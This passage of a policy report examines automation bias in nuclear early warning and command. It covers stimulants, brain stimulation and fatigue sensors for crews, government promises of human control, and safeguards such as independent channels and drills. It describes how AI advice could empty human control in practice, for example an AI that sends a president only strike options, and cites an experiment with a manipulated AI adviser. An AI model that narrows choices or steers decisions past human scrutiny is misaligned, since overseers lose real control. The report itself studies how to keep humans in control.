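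Stolen data could be dangerous even if the warning system kept working. An enemy that could read officers' stress or doubt during a crisis might conclude that they would hesitate to retaliate, and take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. This is speculation, but Binnendijk and colleagues expect foreign intelligence services to want information about operators' emotional and cognitive states.

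### What militaries have funded and announced

DARPA has invested in brain technology since the 1970s. In 2018 it requested proposals for non-surgical interfaces that would let able-bodied soldiers work with AI systems. Patrissi puts the programme's budget at about $125 million, shared among six research organisations. Afina writes that Russia, China and South Korea are also investigating the technology.

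The British defence ministry and the German armed forces published a joint report on human augmentation in May 2021. According to Favaro and Schwarz, it treats "the person as a platform" and presents augmentation as the missing part of efforts to combine people and machines. They add that China and France published reports showing that both countries were ready to augment their personnel. Their source on China, though, is a 2019 article from an American think tank, which is weaker evidence than a Chinese government document would be.

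These programmes show real interest, but the research they fund is still a long way from producing a fielded device. In 2020, Binnendijk and colleagues described military interfaces as still in basic research. Five years later, Mantellassi and Madziwa found that military uses of neurotechnology were in their very early stages, with much of the work confined to laboratories in a few countries.

They list possible uses in controlling drones, training, medical care and intelligence, but not in nuclear command. Patrissi, who writes about nuclear command, calls the dangers there "still notional" and names no state that plans to use interfaces in it. A government could be keeping such a plan secret. It could also adopt the technology elsewhere in its forces first, then extend it to nuclear command for compatibility or out of fear of falling behind a rival. Favaro and Schwarz take the possibility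 of such a race seriously, but also urge scepticism about the hype around augmentation.

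## Drugs, brain stimulation and monitoring for tired operators

Stimulant drugs, brain stimulation and body sensors are all ways to deal with fatigue in nuclear crews. Favaro and Schwarz hope that body sensors will prevent accidents. All three might help an officer stay awake and react quickly, but an officer facing a false warning also has to notice that the machine could be wrong.

### How tired the crews are

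Favaro and Schwarz write that the isolation, monotony and confinement of nuclear duty can cause serious behavioural problems. They add that missile crews on prolonged alert have reported hallucinations, slowed movements and poor vigilance (the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long watch).

Storm and Gray (1978), in *Minuteman Missile Crew Fatigue and 24-Hour Alerts*, followed 12 two-man crews on ordinary duty in Montana for ten days as the Air Force introduced 24-hour shifts underground. The new schedule saved manpower because the two men took turns sleeping at their post, so a second crew no longer had to rest at the site. The men averaged 5.9 hours of broken sleep on alert, compared with 8.1 hours on ordinary nights, and finished moderately tired, but they recovered after one night at home.

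Storm and Gray judged the schedule realistic, but they relied on questionnaires, sleep records and urine samples, and did not test how well tired officers did the job. They expected performance to suffer, especially between two and six in the morning, after 36 to 48 hours without sleep, which crews could reach in a long crisis.

Ten days is too short to show how years of this duty affect officers. In a 2020 health assessment described in the *Silver Lining Study* (2024), 76% of the missile officers who responded struggled to be rested for duty, and 29% never felt adequately rested. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013) reported that 13 launch officers interviewed by RAND averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale where 4 or more meant burnout. That is a small sample, but RAND's *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* also found complaints about staffing, leadership and isolation.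 For *Perceptions of the Effects of Launch Control Center Environmental Exposures* (2026), Ramie surveyed 139 missile officers and interviewed 17, and reported disrupted sleep, widespread stress and a "culture of silence".

These officers only check codes, so exhaustion is more likely to make them get a procedure wrong than believe a false warning. Warning officers have to use more judgement, which exhaustion could impair, but there is less evidence about them. In Soltisz, Nicholas and colleagues' *Subjective and Objective Sleep and Mood Outcomes*, 39 Space Force shift workers who alternated between 8-hour and 12-hour shifts reported worsening mental health and more anger over six months. They were not specifically missile warning crews. A comparison group of 50 drone operators on steady 8-hour shifts did better on these measures, but the two groups had different jobs and ranks, so the schedule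 may not explain the gap.

The known false missile warnings also do not show that tired people caused them. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, equipment or software failed and the crews recognised the error, twice in the middle of the night. Fatigue might still have mattered if the contradictions in the evidence had been harder to spot.

### What the Personnel Reliability Program checks

The United States screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. The program's manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), requires them to be "dependable, mentally alert, and technically proficient". Commanders use background investigations, medical records, drug tests, interviews and reports from colleagues to decide who qualifies, and continue to monitor those who do.

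The program mainly guards against untrustworthy or unstable insiders. Its detailed list of concerns includes mental disorders, debt, crime, drugs, alcohol and security violations, but not ordinary tiredness. Its examples of jobs that need certification include missile crews and people who handle launch messages, but not missile warning officers. The manual applies to Defense Department organisations, so it does not cover the president.

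A commander must decide whether to suspend someone if medication or short-term stress might impair their work. A stimulant meant to improve an officer's performance could therefore trigger a review of the officer's fitness for duty. A suspension can last up to three months at first, and the commander can extend it to a year. The manual does not call for suspending people who say they are tired, but an officer who fears losing the job has a reason not to report fatigue.

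### Stimulants

The US Air Force used dextroamphetamine as its "go pill" for more than 60 years and later approved modafinil for some bomber missions, according to Woodring's *Air Force scientists battle aviator fatigue*. The best evidence comes from trials with pilots, because no comparable trials with missile warning crews appear to exist. Ehlert and Wilson (2021), in *Stimulant Use as a Fatigue Countermeasure in Aviation*, reviewed 12 studies with 164 participants. In the main series of studies, Army researchers kept helicopter pilots awake for 37 hours or more and measured how accurately they held a heading, height and speed. Each pilot flew several sessions on the drug and several on a placebo.

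The table gives the results for these trials and two others. Pilots took three doses during the night and morning.

| Pilots and setting | Each dose | Hours awake | Flying compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 men, helicopter simulator | Dextroamphetamine, 10 mg | 37 | Better on four types of manoeuvre |
| 10 men, real helicopter | Dextroamphetamine, 10 mg | 37 | Better on six types |
| 6 women, helicopter simulator | Dextroamphetamine, 10 mg | 37 | Better on five types |
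| 6 pilots, helicopter simulator | Dextroamphetamine, 10 mg | 64 | Better on every type |
| 6 pilots, helicopter simulator | Modafinil, 200 mg | 40 | Better on two types |
| 10 men, fighter simulator | Modafinil, 100 mg | 37 | Better on five types |
| 18 pilots, mostly real helicopter | Modafinil, 100 mg, or dextroamphetamine, 5 mg | 40 | No significant difference |

The drugs helped most in the early morning, when sleepy pilots on a placebo flew worst. But these results are counts of statistically significant differences, which do not show how much better the pilots flew. The trials were also very small. The last one used half the usual dose of dextroamphetamine, which may explain why that drug made no difference. Dose is less likely to explain why modafinil made no difference either, since the fighter pilots took the same amount and benefited.

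Holding a steady course is also very different from doubting a missile warning. *The effects of modafinil, caffeine, and dextroamphetamine on judgments* reports a 2008 trial with people who had been awake for 47 hours. The trial was motivated by the fact that stimulants can restore alertness, but their effect on emotional perception and judgement was unclear.

Modafinil may make people worse at judging their own performance. Baranski and Pigeau found in 1997 that sleep-deprived people on a placebo or dextroamphetamine could still tell how well they were doing on mental tasks, while those on modafinil overestimated their performance, especially two to four hours after a dose. A randomised trial, *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, found some benefit to driving but also a possible increase in overconfidence.

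The newest evidence is less clear. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025) kept 11 military student pilots awake for 24 hours. Modafinil improved their results on a reaction test at 2 and 4 a.m. The pilots' ratings of their own performance tracked their reaction times on the placebo but not on modafinil. The drug may have made them overconfident, or it may have kept everyone fast, so that their times varied less and left less for the ratings to track.

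This makes users' reports hard to interpret. In Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues' *Subjective effects of modafinil in military fighter pilots during deployment* (2022), pilots reported a benefit on 95% of flights, with no sign of harm to flight safety. The pilots may well have been right, but a drug that made them overrate their performance would also produce favourable reports.

An overconfident warning officer might trust a first impression too much and dismiss a genuine alarm, or accept a false one without checking the sensors. No published experiment appears to have given people a stimulant and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, then measured how often they followed the aid. Such a test would need both false alarms and genuine ones, because if every alarm were false, a drug that only made people more likely to reject alarms would look helpful.

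Stimulants may still be useful, because checking a machine takes attention and an officer who is nodding off has little to spare. However, the pilots in the Wingelaar-Jagt study felt the greatest effect two to three hours after taking modafinil, and a Russian missile takes about half an hour to arrive. The drug could therefore help a warning officer who had taken it earlier in a long watch, but it would act too slowly to help a president just woken by the alarm.

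The drugs also have side effects. In the trial with the highest modafinil dose, the most common were vertigo, nausea and dizziness. Critics of dextroamphetamine worry about impaired judgement and addiction. Some blamed the drug for the Tarnak Farms incident of 2002, in which an American pilot bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, although Ehlert and Wilson cite a later investigation suggesting that it had no significant role.

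### Brain stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery and does not send the user a message. Mantellassi and Madziwa write that techniques of this kind aim to change how the nervous system transmits signals, which can affect the senses, movement or thinking.

Air Force researchers have tested brain stimulation as an alternative to caffeine. In *A comparison of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation and caffeine on vigilance and cognitive performance during extended wakefulness*, McIntire and colleagues (2014) kept volunteers awake through the night and gave some of them half an hour of stimulation to the front of the brain. Those volunteers maintained their vigilance better than people who received caffeine or a sham treatment, and they felt less tired.

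Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions of brain stimulation in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined, which is a reason for caution about the Air Force result. Critics replied that combining different tasks and electrode positions could hide a real effect. The pooled studies also did not focus on exhausted people, who have more room to improve, so the Air Force result could still be right. Independent teams would need to confirm it in larger trials before a warning centre could depend on it.

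Even if brain stimulation reliably improved vigilance, it would solve only part of the problem, because someone who spots more signals on a screen will not necessarily question a false signal from the computer. As with stimulants, no published study appears to have tested whether brain stimulation helps people catch more of an automated aid's mistakes.

### What a sensor can tell a commander

Wearable sensors don't change the body, so their value depends on what people do with the data. Markwald, Roma and colleagues, in *Wearable Data Utility and Perceived Value*, gave sleep-tracking rings to 1,362 US Navy sailors on nine destroyers that deployed in 2024 and 2025. Commanders received group reports every two weeks. In response, some introduced quiet hours, moved drills or added rest periods, and one cleared the ship's schedule for two days before and after dangerous transits.

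The data had large gaps. About a third of the sailors provided readings on fewer than a quarter of the available nights, and only 27% did so on more than three-quarters. Sailors most often cited safety concerns about wearing a ring at work. Others had trouble with batteries or with uploading the data. Such a device would be easier to use in a warning centre than on a warship, but commanders would still have to decide what a missing reading meant.

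A sleep record also does not show whether someone can do the job. The rings in the study by Soltisz and colleagues track total sleep time well enough for research. But the Space Force workers' heart rate variability, which the researchers treat as a sign of capacity to adapt to stress, improved while the workers reported worse mental health. A commander who saw only that reading would have thought they were coping better. Neither ring study tested how often the device would label a fit person unfit.

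That error rate matters because most people who report for duty are fit. Suppose a sensor screens 1,000 officers before their shifts, and that it flags 90% of unfit officers and wrongly flags 10% of fit ones.

| Officers who are really unfit | Unfit officers flagged | Fit officers flagged | Share of flagged officers who are fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (an ordinary day) | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 84% |
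| 20% (a long crisis) | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 31% |

On an ordinary day, more than four in five of the officers removed because of the sensor would be fit for duty. If officers worked in pairs and the sensor's errors were independent, about 22% of crews would lose at least one member. A commander could instead give flagged officers a second test and remove only those who failed both. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, the number of fit officers removed would fall from 98 to about 10, but about four of the 20 unfit officers would then stay on duty.

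In a long crisis, more people would be exhausted, so most of the officers flagged by a sensor really would be unfit, but replacements would be hardest to find. Stress might also trigger the sensor. During the fight in which USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a sensor might have flagged much of the ship's crew, and the captain could not have replaced them all.

People can also trust a fitness-for-duty monitor too much. A commander who sees a green light may stop looking for slurred speech or a blank stare, and an officer may ignore their own exhaustion because a sleep-tracking ring shows that they slept well. Missing these signs because the monitor gave no warning would be an omission error, and the tired officer could then make a commission error by acting on a false missile alert.

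### Automation that responds to the operator

Some engineers want the computer to act on the readings and take over work when the operator is struggling. Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, tested this for the Air Force with people controlling simulated drones. Software used brain and body signals to estimate when a person was overloaded and then gave them help. Participants performed better with this help than with no help or help given at random, and they did best when the researchers set the overload threshold separately for each person.

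This is good evidence that the timing of help matters. But the help in that experiment was useful, and the signals measured workload in a demanding task, not drowsiness during a quiet night.

The same design could be dangerous in a warning centre, because it would give the computer more of the work when the officer was least able to check it. If the computer had caused the false alarm, the sensor would have removed the last check on it. A safer response to signs of fatigue would be to call in a rested colleague and show both officers the separate satellite and radar readings. The computer could take over routine record-keeping while the officers made the assessment.

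### Consent under orders

Favaro and Schwarz ask whether soldiers can freely consent to augmentation when their employer and peers expect it, and note that conscription makes the problem worse. Drugs wear off and an officer can take off a monitoring ring, so these measures raise fewer difficulties than an implant. But an officer who believes that refusing would end their career is not choosing freely, even if the measure is officially voluntary.

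Monitoring operators for fatigue can create a conflict between protecting their privacy and keeping tired people off watch. Military Times' *Starlink Oura rings to help monitor sailor fatigue underway* (2025) described a Navy project that would protect volunteers by making their data anonymous. The commanders in Markwald's study wanted names so that they could replace a tired helmsman before a difficult manoeuvre. Commanders can use anonymous data to improve a ship's timetable, but they need names to keep a particular exhausted officer off watch. If the data include names, however, people may not wear the ring. Markwald and colleagues recommend assurances that nobody will use the data to punish sailors. Nuclear crews would need those assurances even more, because they can easily be suspended over a doubt about their reliability.

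### More crews and better schedules

The military might also use these tools to demand more of people. Major Ross Jensen writes in *Fatigue Management Training for Maximum Endurance Flight in the Mobility Air Force* that Air Force planners already expect some Pacific missions to keep aircrews on duty for up to 48 hours, twice the current limit. He proposes training to manage the fatigue, and does not show that drugs or sensors caused the longer missions. Still, if a pill made a 16-hour watch feel like a 12-hour one, a short-staffed commander would be tempted to schedule 16 hours. The officer on watch would then be no more alert than on a 12-hour watch without the pill, but might be more confident.

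Simple changes to the schedule have a better record. During the Covid-19 pandemic, missile crews in Montana grew from two people to three or four and moved to a three-week cycle of seven days on alert, seven of recovery and seven of training and office work. According to the *Silver Lining Study*, missed alerts per month fell by 86%, and sleep and fatigue no longer appeared among the officers' concerns in the next health assessment. DVIDS, the military's media service, describes a similar rotation at another missile wing.

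The Montana study had no comparison group, and the base also improved the crews' surroundings and taught them about sleep, so the schedule may not explain all of the benefit. Crews went from one day at a time in the field to seven, so shorter duty alone can't explain it either. Extra crew members and protected time to recover probably mattered more. The researchers put the safe limit at seven days because fatigue from the work set in between the eighth and tenth days.

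Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or three people working 56 hours each or four working 42. The four-person roster costs more because it needs a third more staff, and shorter watches would add handovers at which one officer could forget to tell the next about a faulty sensor. But the extra officers would not need a drug, and in a crisis some of them could come in rested.

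Commanders can also order operators not to drink. *Space Force squadron barred from alcohol amid US-Israeli strikes on Iran* (Stassis, 2026) reports that on 28 February 2026, as the strikes began, the Space Force banned all alcohol for a Colorado squadron that operates a missile warning system. This order required no sensors and did not take any fit officers off duty.

Nobody seems to have tested whether rested officers are better at catching a warning computer's mistakes, so this evidence is missing for better schedules as well as for augmentation. Sleep is still the safer choice, because it treats the cause of the fatigue and carries no known risk of making officers overrate themselves. Ehlert and Wilson think the prescription drugs work, but they rank good sleep and planned naps ahead of them. Stimulants make most sense as a backup for when the relief crew cannot get through.

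## Promises of human control over nuclear weapons, and what would make them work

In their public statements about AI, the nuclear powers mostly promise that people will stay in control. They do not specify the conditions that would help officers catch a warning computer's mistake, such as rest and separate sensor readings. Some of the promises cover only the decision to launch, but automation bias affects how people judge the warnings and advice that precede it.

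### What governments have promised

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, quotes the main national commitments. The table lists them alongside a United Nations resolution.

| Date | Who | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Advice, decision and execution |
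| 2024 | US Congress | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
| November 2024 | United States and China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems | The whole system |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human judgement will "play a decisive role" | Not specified |
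| 2026 | United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice and execution |

The joint promise of 2022 covers much more than the launch decision, since "informing" a decision must include warning and advice. But as Su and colleagues point out, governments have never specified which actions count as critical. The American wording of 2026 leaves out "all actions critical to". This may only be an abbreviation, but one person anywhere in the process would satisfy the literal wording.

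The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is much narrower. It would still allow an AI to assess the warning, rank the options and draft the recommendation. The 2024 American law protects human control at a later stage, when crews carry out an order the president has already given.

Russia's promise is new. Su and colleagues found no clear official Russian position in 2025, although the commander of the country's missile forces had said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical". In its 2026 report for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia calls the human role "an immutable constant".

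An attempt to spread the 2022 promise to more countries failed. The United States put it in a draft declaration on military AI in 2023, then took it out. According to Su and colleagues, officials from countries without nuclear weapons feared that endorsing human control would seem to legitimise human decisions to use the weapons.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than the national promises by asking nuclear powers to publish policies that put human control into practice, though the Assembly cannot enforce this request. In committee, 118 countries voted for the draft, 44 abstained and nine voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, according to a United Nations press release. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution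 or abstained. The United States, Britain and France declined to support a broader version of human control, but their votes do not mean that they oppose human control itself, since the resolution takes note of their own promises.

The resolution describes automation bias as something that affects "training data and algorithmic design". It warns of distorted decision-making and shorter response times, but does not mention the possibility that an officer will believe a wrong output.

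Diplomacy in 2026 added little. The treaty conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that governments met in Geneva for three days in June to discuss military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices. Kimball called exchanges of this kind inconclusive.

### What Strategic Command wants from AI

Strategic Command wants to use AI to analyse information for decisions, which is where automation bias occurs. Kimball quotes its commander as saying in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage". In March 2026, the next commander told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they allowed it to analyse and interpret "vast data streams". An officer who sees the AI's interpretation instead of the data is less likely to notice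 a mistake.

Scharre and Depp (2026) give a calmer picture in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it still works on uses such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. Both accounts can be true, because Strategic Command can depend on AI to analyse data while the department as a whole gives nuclear uses low priority.

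The United States already uses older, rule-based AI to merge early warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 specialists. The participants knew of no agreed American guidance for judging proposals to add more automation. They also thought much of the equipment was too old to run modern AI, which leaves time to write such guidance.

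### Keeping the promise while adding nothing

In a hypothetical regional war, an enemy has used one small nuclear weapon. An AI sorts through hundreds of possible responses and sends three to the president's advisers, all nuclear strikes. An officer has one minute to approve the list and does so. The president chooses the mildest strike, and the crews carry it out.

People approved the advice, made the decision and turned the keys, so the government has technically kept even the 2022 promise. But the officer had no time to ask what the AI had left out, and automatic approval would have produced the same list of options. Leaving out "no launch" could easily matter, because in simulated launch decisions many people reportedly choose not to launch when that option is explicit.

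A government could use drills to test whether its officers can tell true missile warnings from false ones. If officers confirm 95% of true warnings and 95% of false ones, their approval carries no information. If they confirm 95% of true warnings but only 19% of false ones, an approval multiplies the odds of a real attack by five. In the earlier hypothetical crisis, where an alarm left the chance of attack at 50%, an approval would raise it to 83% and a refusal would lower it to about 6%.

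No promise in the table requires such a test. Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have produced a more demanding idea of control. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report in which states said operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation, and must be able to exercise judgement, change the mission and switch the system off. The officer with the list of three strikes would not have enough information. Extending these requirements to nuclear advice would be difficult, since Russia objects to discussing "forms and degrees of human involvement" even for conventional weapons.

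Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use, and independent auditors to check them. The auditors could use drill results like those above as a measure. However, governments would be reluctant to reveal how often their officers accept false warnings, because an enemy could exploit that information.

### Keeping AI out of warning and advice

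The simplest safeguard is to exclude AI from the functions where its mistakes would do most harm. In the July speech, Kimball proposed that AI used in early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and that AI should not select targets for war plans or during a nuclear war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there may be "no better case for applying the precautionary principle".

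In the crisis experiment with a manipulated AI adviser, people launched far more often when an AI they trusted wrongly told them to. This supports keeping AI from advising on whether to strike. The experiment did not test the effects of good advice, so it does not support excluding AI from everything.

The main objection to a ban on AI in nuclear systems is that it could remove useful tools and still leave the danger in place. Software that discards false missile tracks might prevent some false alarms. Ordinary computer equipment caused the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and a ban would not have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship, which came through ordinary intelligence channels. Other governments would also have no obvious way to check that a country was obeying the ban.

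Supporters of limited use therefore try to separate safe tasks from dangerous ones. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and logistics. They worried less about AI outputs that people have time to check than about those meant to support rapid decisions.

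War planning is harder to classify. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists planning, along with predictive maintenance, among the areas where AI could improve efficiency, provided that human judgement is preserved in critical decisions. The workshop participants considered planning high risk, and Kimball would keep AI out of target selection. Planners have months to check an AI's work, which favours allowing it. But their plans go into the book of options that a president would open in a crisis, when there might be no time to discover that the AI had left something out. A reasonable compromise would let AI check human-written plans for errors and leave the choice of options to the planners.

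### Independent channels, uncertainty and origin

Separate channels of assessment have the best historical evidence of any safeguard, because direct sensor data showed that the attacks on American screens in 1979 and 1980 were false. Burga proposes applying the same principle to AI by running differently trained systems in parallel without letting them share outputs, but nobody has tested this in a warning centre.

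A government would still need a rule for when the channels disagree. Suppose each of two independent channels misses 1% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods.

| Officers treat a warning as valid if: | Attacks missed | Quiet periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels report an attack | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Either channel reports an attack | 0.01% | About 2% |

A second channel that can confirm an attack but not veto an alarm therefore doubles the number of false alarms. Leaders who fear losing their missiles in a surprise attack might prefer that rule anyway. Kimball also says the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, which could make it harder to keep channels separate.

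Displays could also show how uncertain an assessment is and where each claim came from. The case of the Chinese ship is a good argument for showing where claims came from, but a numerical estimate of uncertainty is harder to trust. To check whether a system's "90% likely" assessments are right about 90% of the time, engineers need many of them and a record of what happened. Su and colleagues note that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI systems well, and this shortage also makes a system's confidence almost impossible to check.

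People may also use the information selectively. Pogrebna and Paul's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026), a workshop report for the European Leadership Network, describes groups that worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added deepfakes, cyber disruption and AI-generated false information, and the third kept these but flagged points where bias might affect the decision. Participants accepted the AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it did not. Some said they "didn't know what it was optimising for".

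If officers behave the same way, one who already expects an attack might accept a doubtful warning and ignore the label. But the workshop is weak evidence on whether the flags helped, because every group saw them last, after two rounds of practice. It was also designed to provoke discussion, not to measure how accurate people's decisions were.

### Practising against aids that fail

The Federation of American Scientists recommends training people to think critically while working with AI under high stress. Burga's experiment tentatively supports including AI failures in that training, because people who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to follow its later bad advice.

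The objection, as with that experiment, is that people may learn to distrust the aid in general or to spot only familiar failures. Trainers should therefore also score people on how they handle true warnings that look doubtful. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis. Senior civilians need the practice most. Chambers and colleagues found that most of a president's advisers had little exposure to the launch procedure, so they might first encounter a failing aid during a real emergency.

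### Giving up launch under attack

If a president did not have to launch before enemy warheads landed, officers would have more time to check a warning. Kimball urges nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The workshop participants noted that leaders can gain decision time in several ways, some less risky than adding AI. On Blair's timeline, computers that worked instantly would give the president at most six more minutes. Dropping the deadline could give much more, and whether a nuclear explosion occurred would show whether the warning was real.

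Governments, however, appear to be holding more firmly to launch-on-warning and launch-under-attack postures, according to Su and colleagues. They quote a retired Chinese colonel, Yang Chengjun, who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. They also report that some analysts think India is building a similar capability, partly by storing missiles in canisters with the warheads already fitted.

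The main objection to giving up launch under attack is the possible loss of deterrence discussed earlier, which is more serious for a country without submarines safely at sea. A rival also could not verify the change, since a government could reverse it with an order. Extra time would not guarantee a proper check either, as the case of the Chinese ship shows. But unlike every other safeguard here, giving up launch under attack limits the damage when the people in the chain of command believe a false warning from a machine.

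### Why a government might want less human control

All these measures assume that governments want people to keep control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, give a reason a government might not. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. If a machine would launch automatically, the threat would no longer depend on a leader's willingness to accept that destruction.

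A survey of British members of parliament and the general public described a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

This is evidence that such a threat could work on the people it targets, but researchers can simply tell survey respondents that the launch is automatic. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine existed and that nobody would switch it off, and accept the risk that a false alarm could trigger it. The closest precedent, the Soviet system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, was not fully automated. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would have passed launch authority to a lower-level officer, who would still have made the final decision.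 It might therefore even have met a human-in-the-loop rule.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch, and that the greater dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. This forecast is compatible with the survey result, because a government could see the bargaining value of an automatic threat and still find it too dangerous. But the survey suggests why a government might keep its promises of human control vague, since rivals who cannot rule out an automatic response may be more cautious. They may also assume the worst and prepare to strike sooner, a danger the workshop participants raised.

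A ban on automatic launch is useful but leaves most of the problem of automation bias unsolved. An article in War on the Rocks argues that ruling out an AI takeover of the arsenal would hardly lower the risk of an unintended launch. A government could fully honour such a ban and still give its president bad advice from an AI.

### Augmented personnel

None of the promises in the table mentions human augmentation. An officer who has a brain–computer interface, or who has been awake for 40 hours on stimulants, is still a human in the loop. The promises require a person to be in control but set no standard for that person's condition or for how information reaches them.

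The Personnel Reliability Program, the closest American rule described earlier, could cover stimulants, but its purpose is to decide who is fit for duty. If Favaro and Schwarz are right about interfaces, even a fit officer could mistake an AI's conclusion for their own.

A rule aimed at that danger would have to cover the device as well as the person. It could require any interface to mark which signals came from a machine, keep a record of them, and show the original sensor readings on a separate screen. Before anyone used the device on watch, engineers would also have to show in trials that wearers could tell the machine's conclusions from their own.
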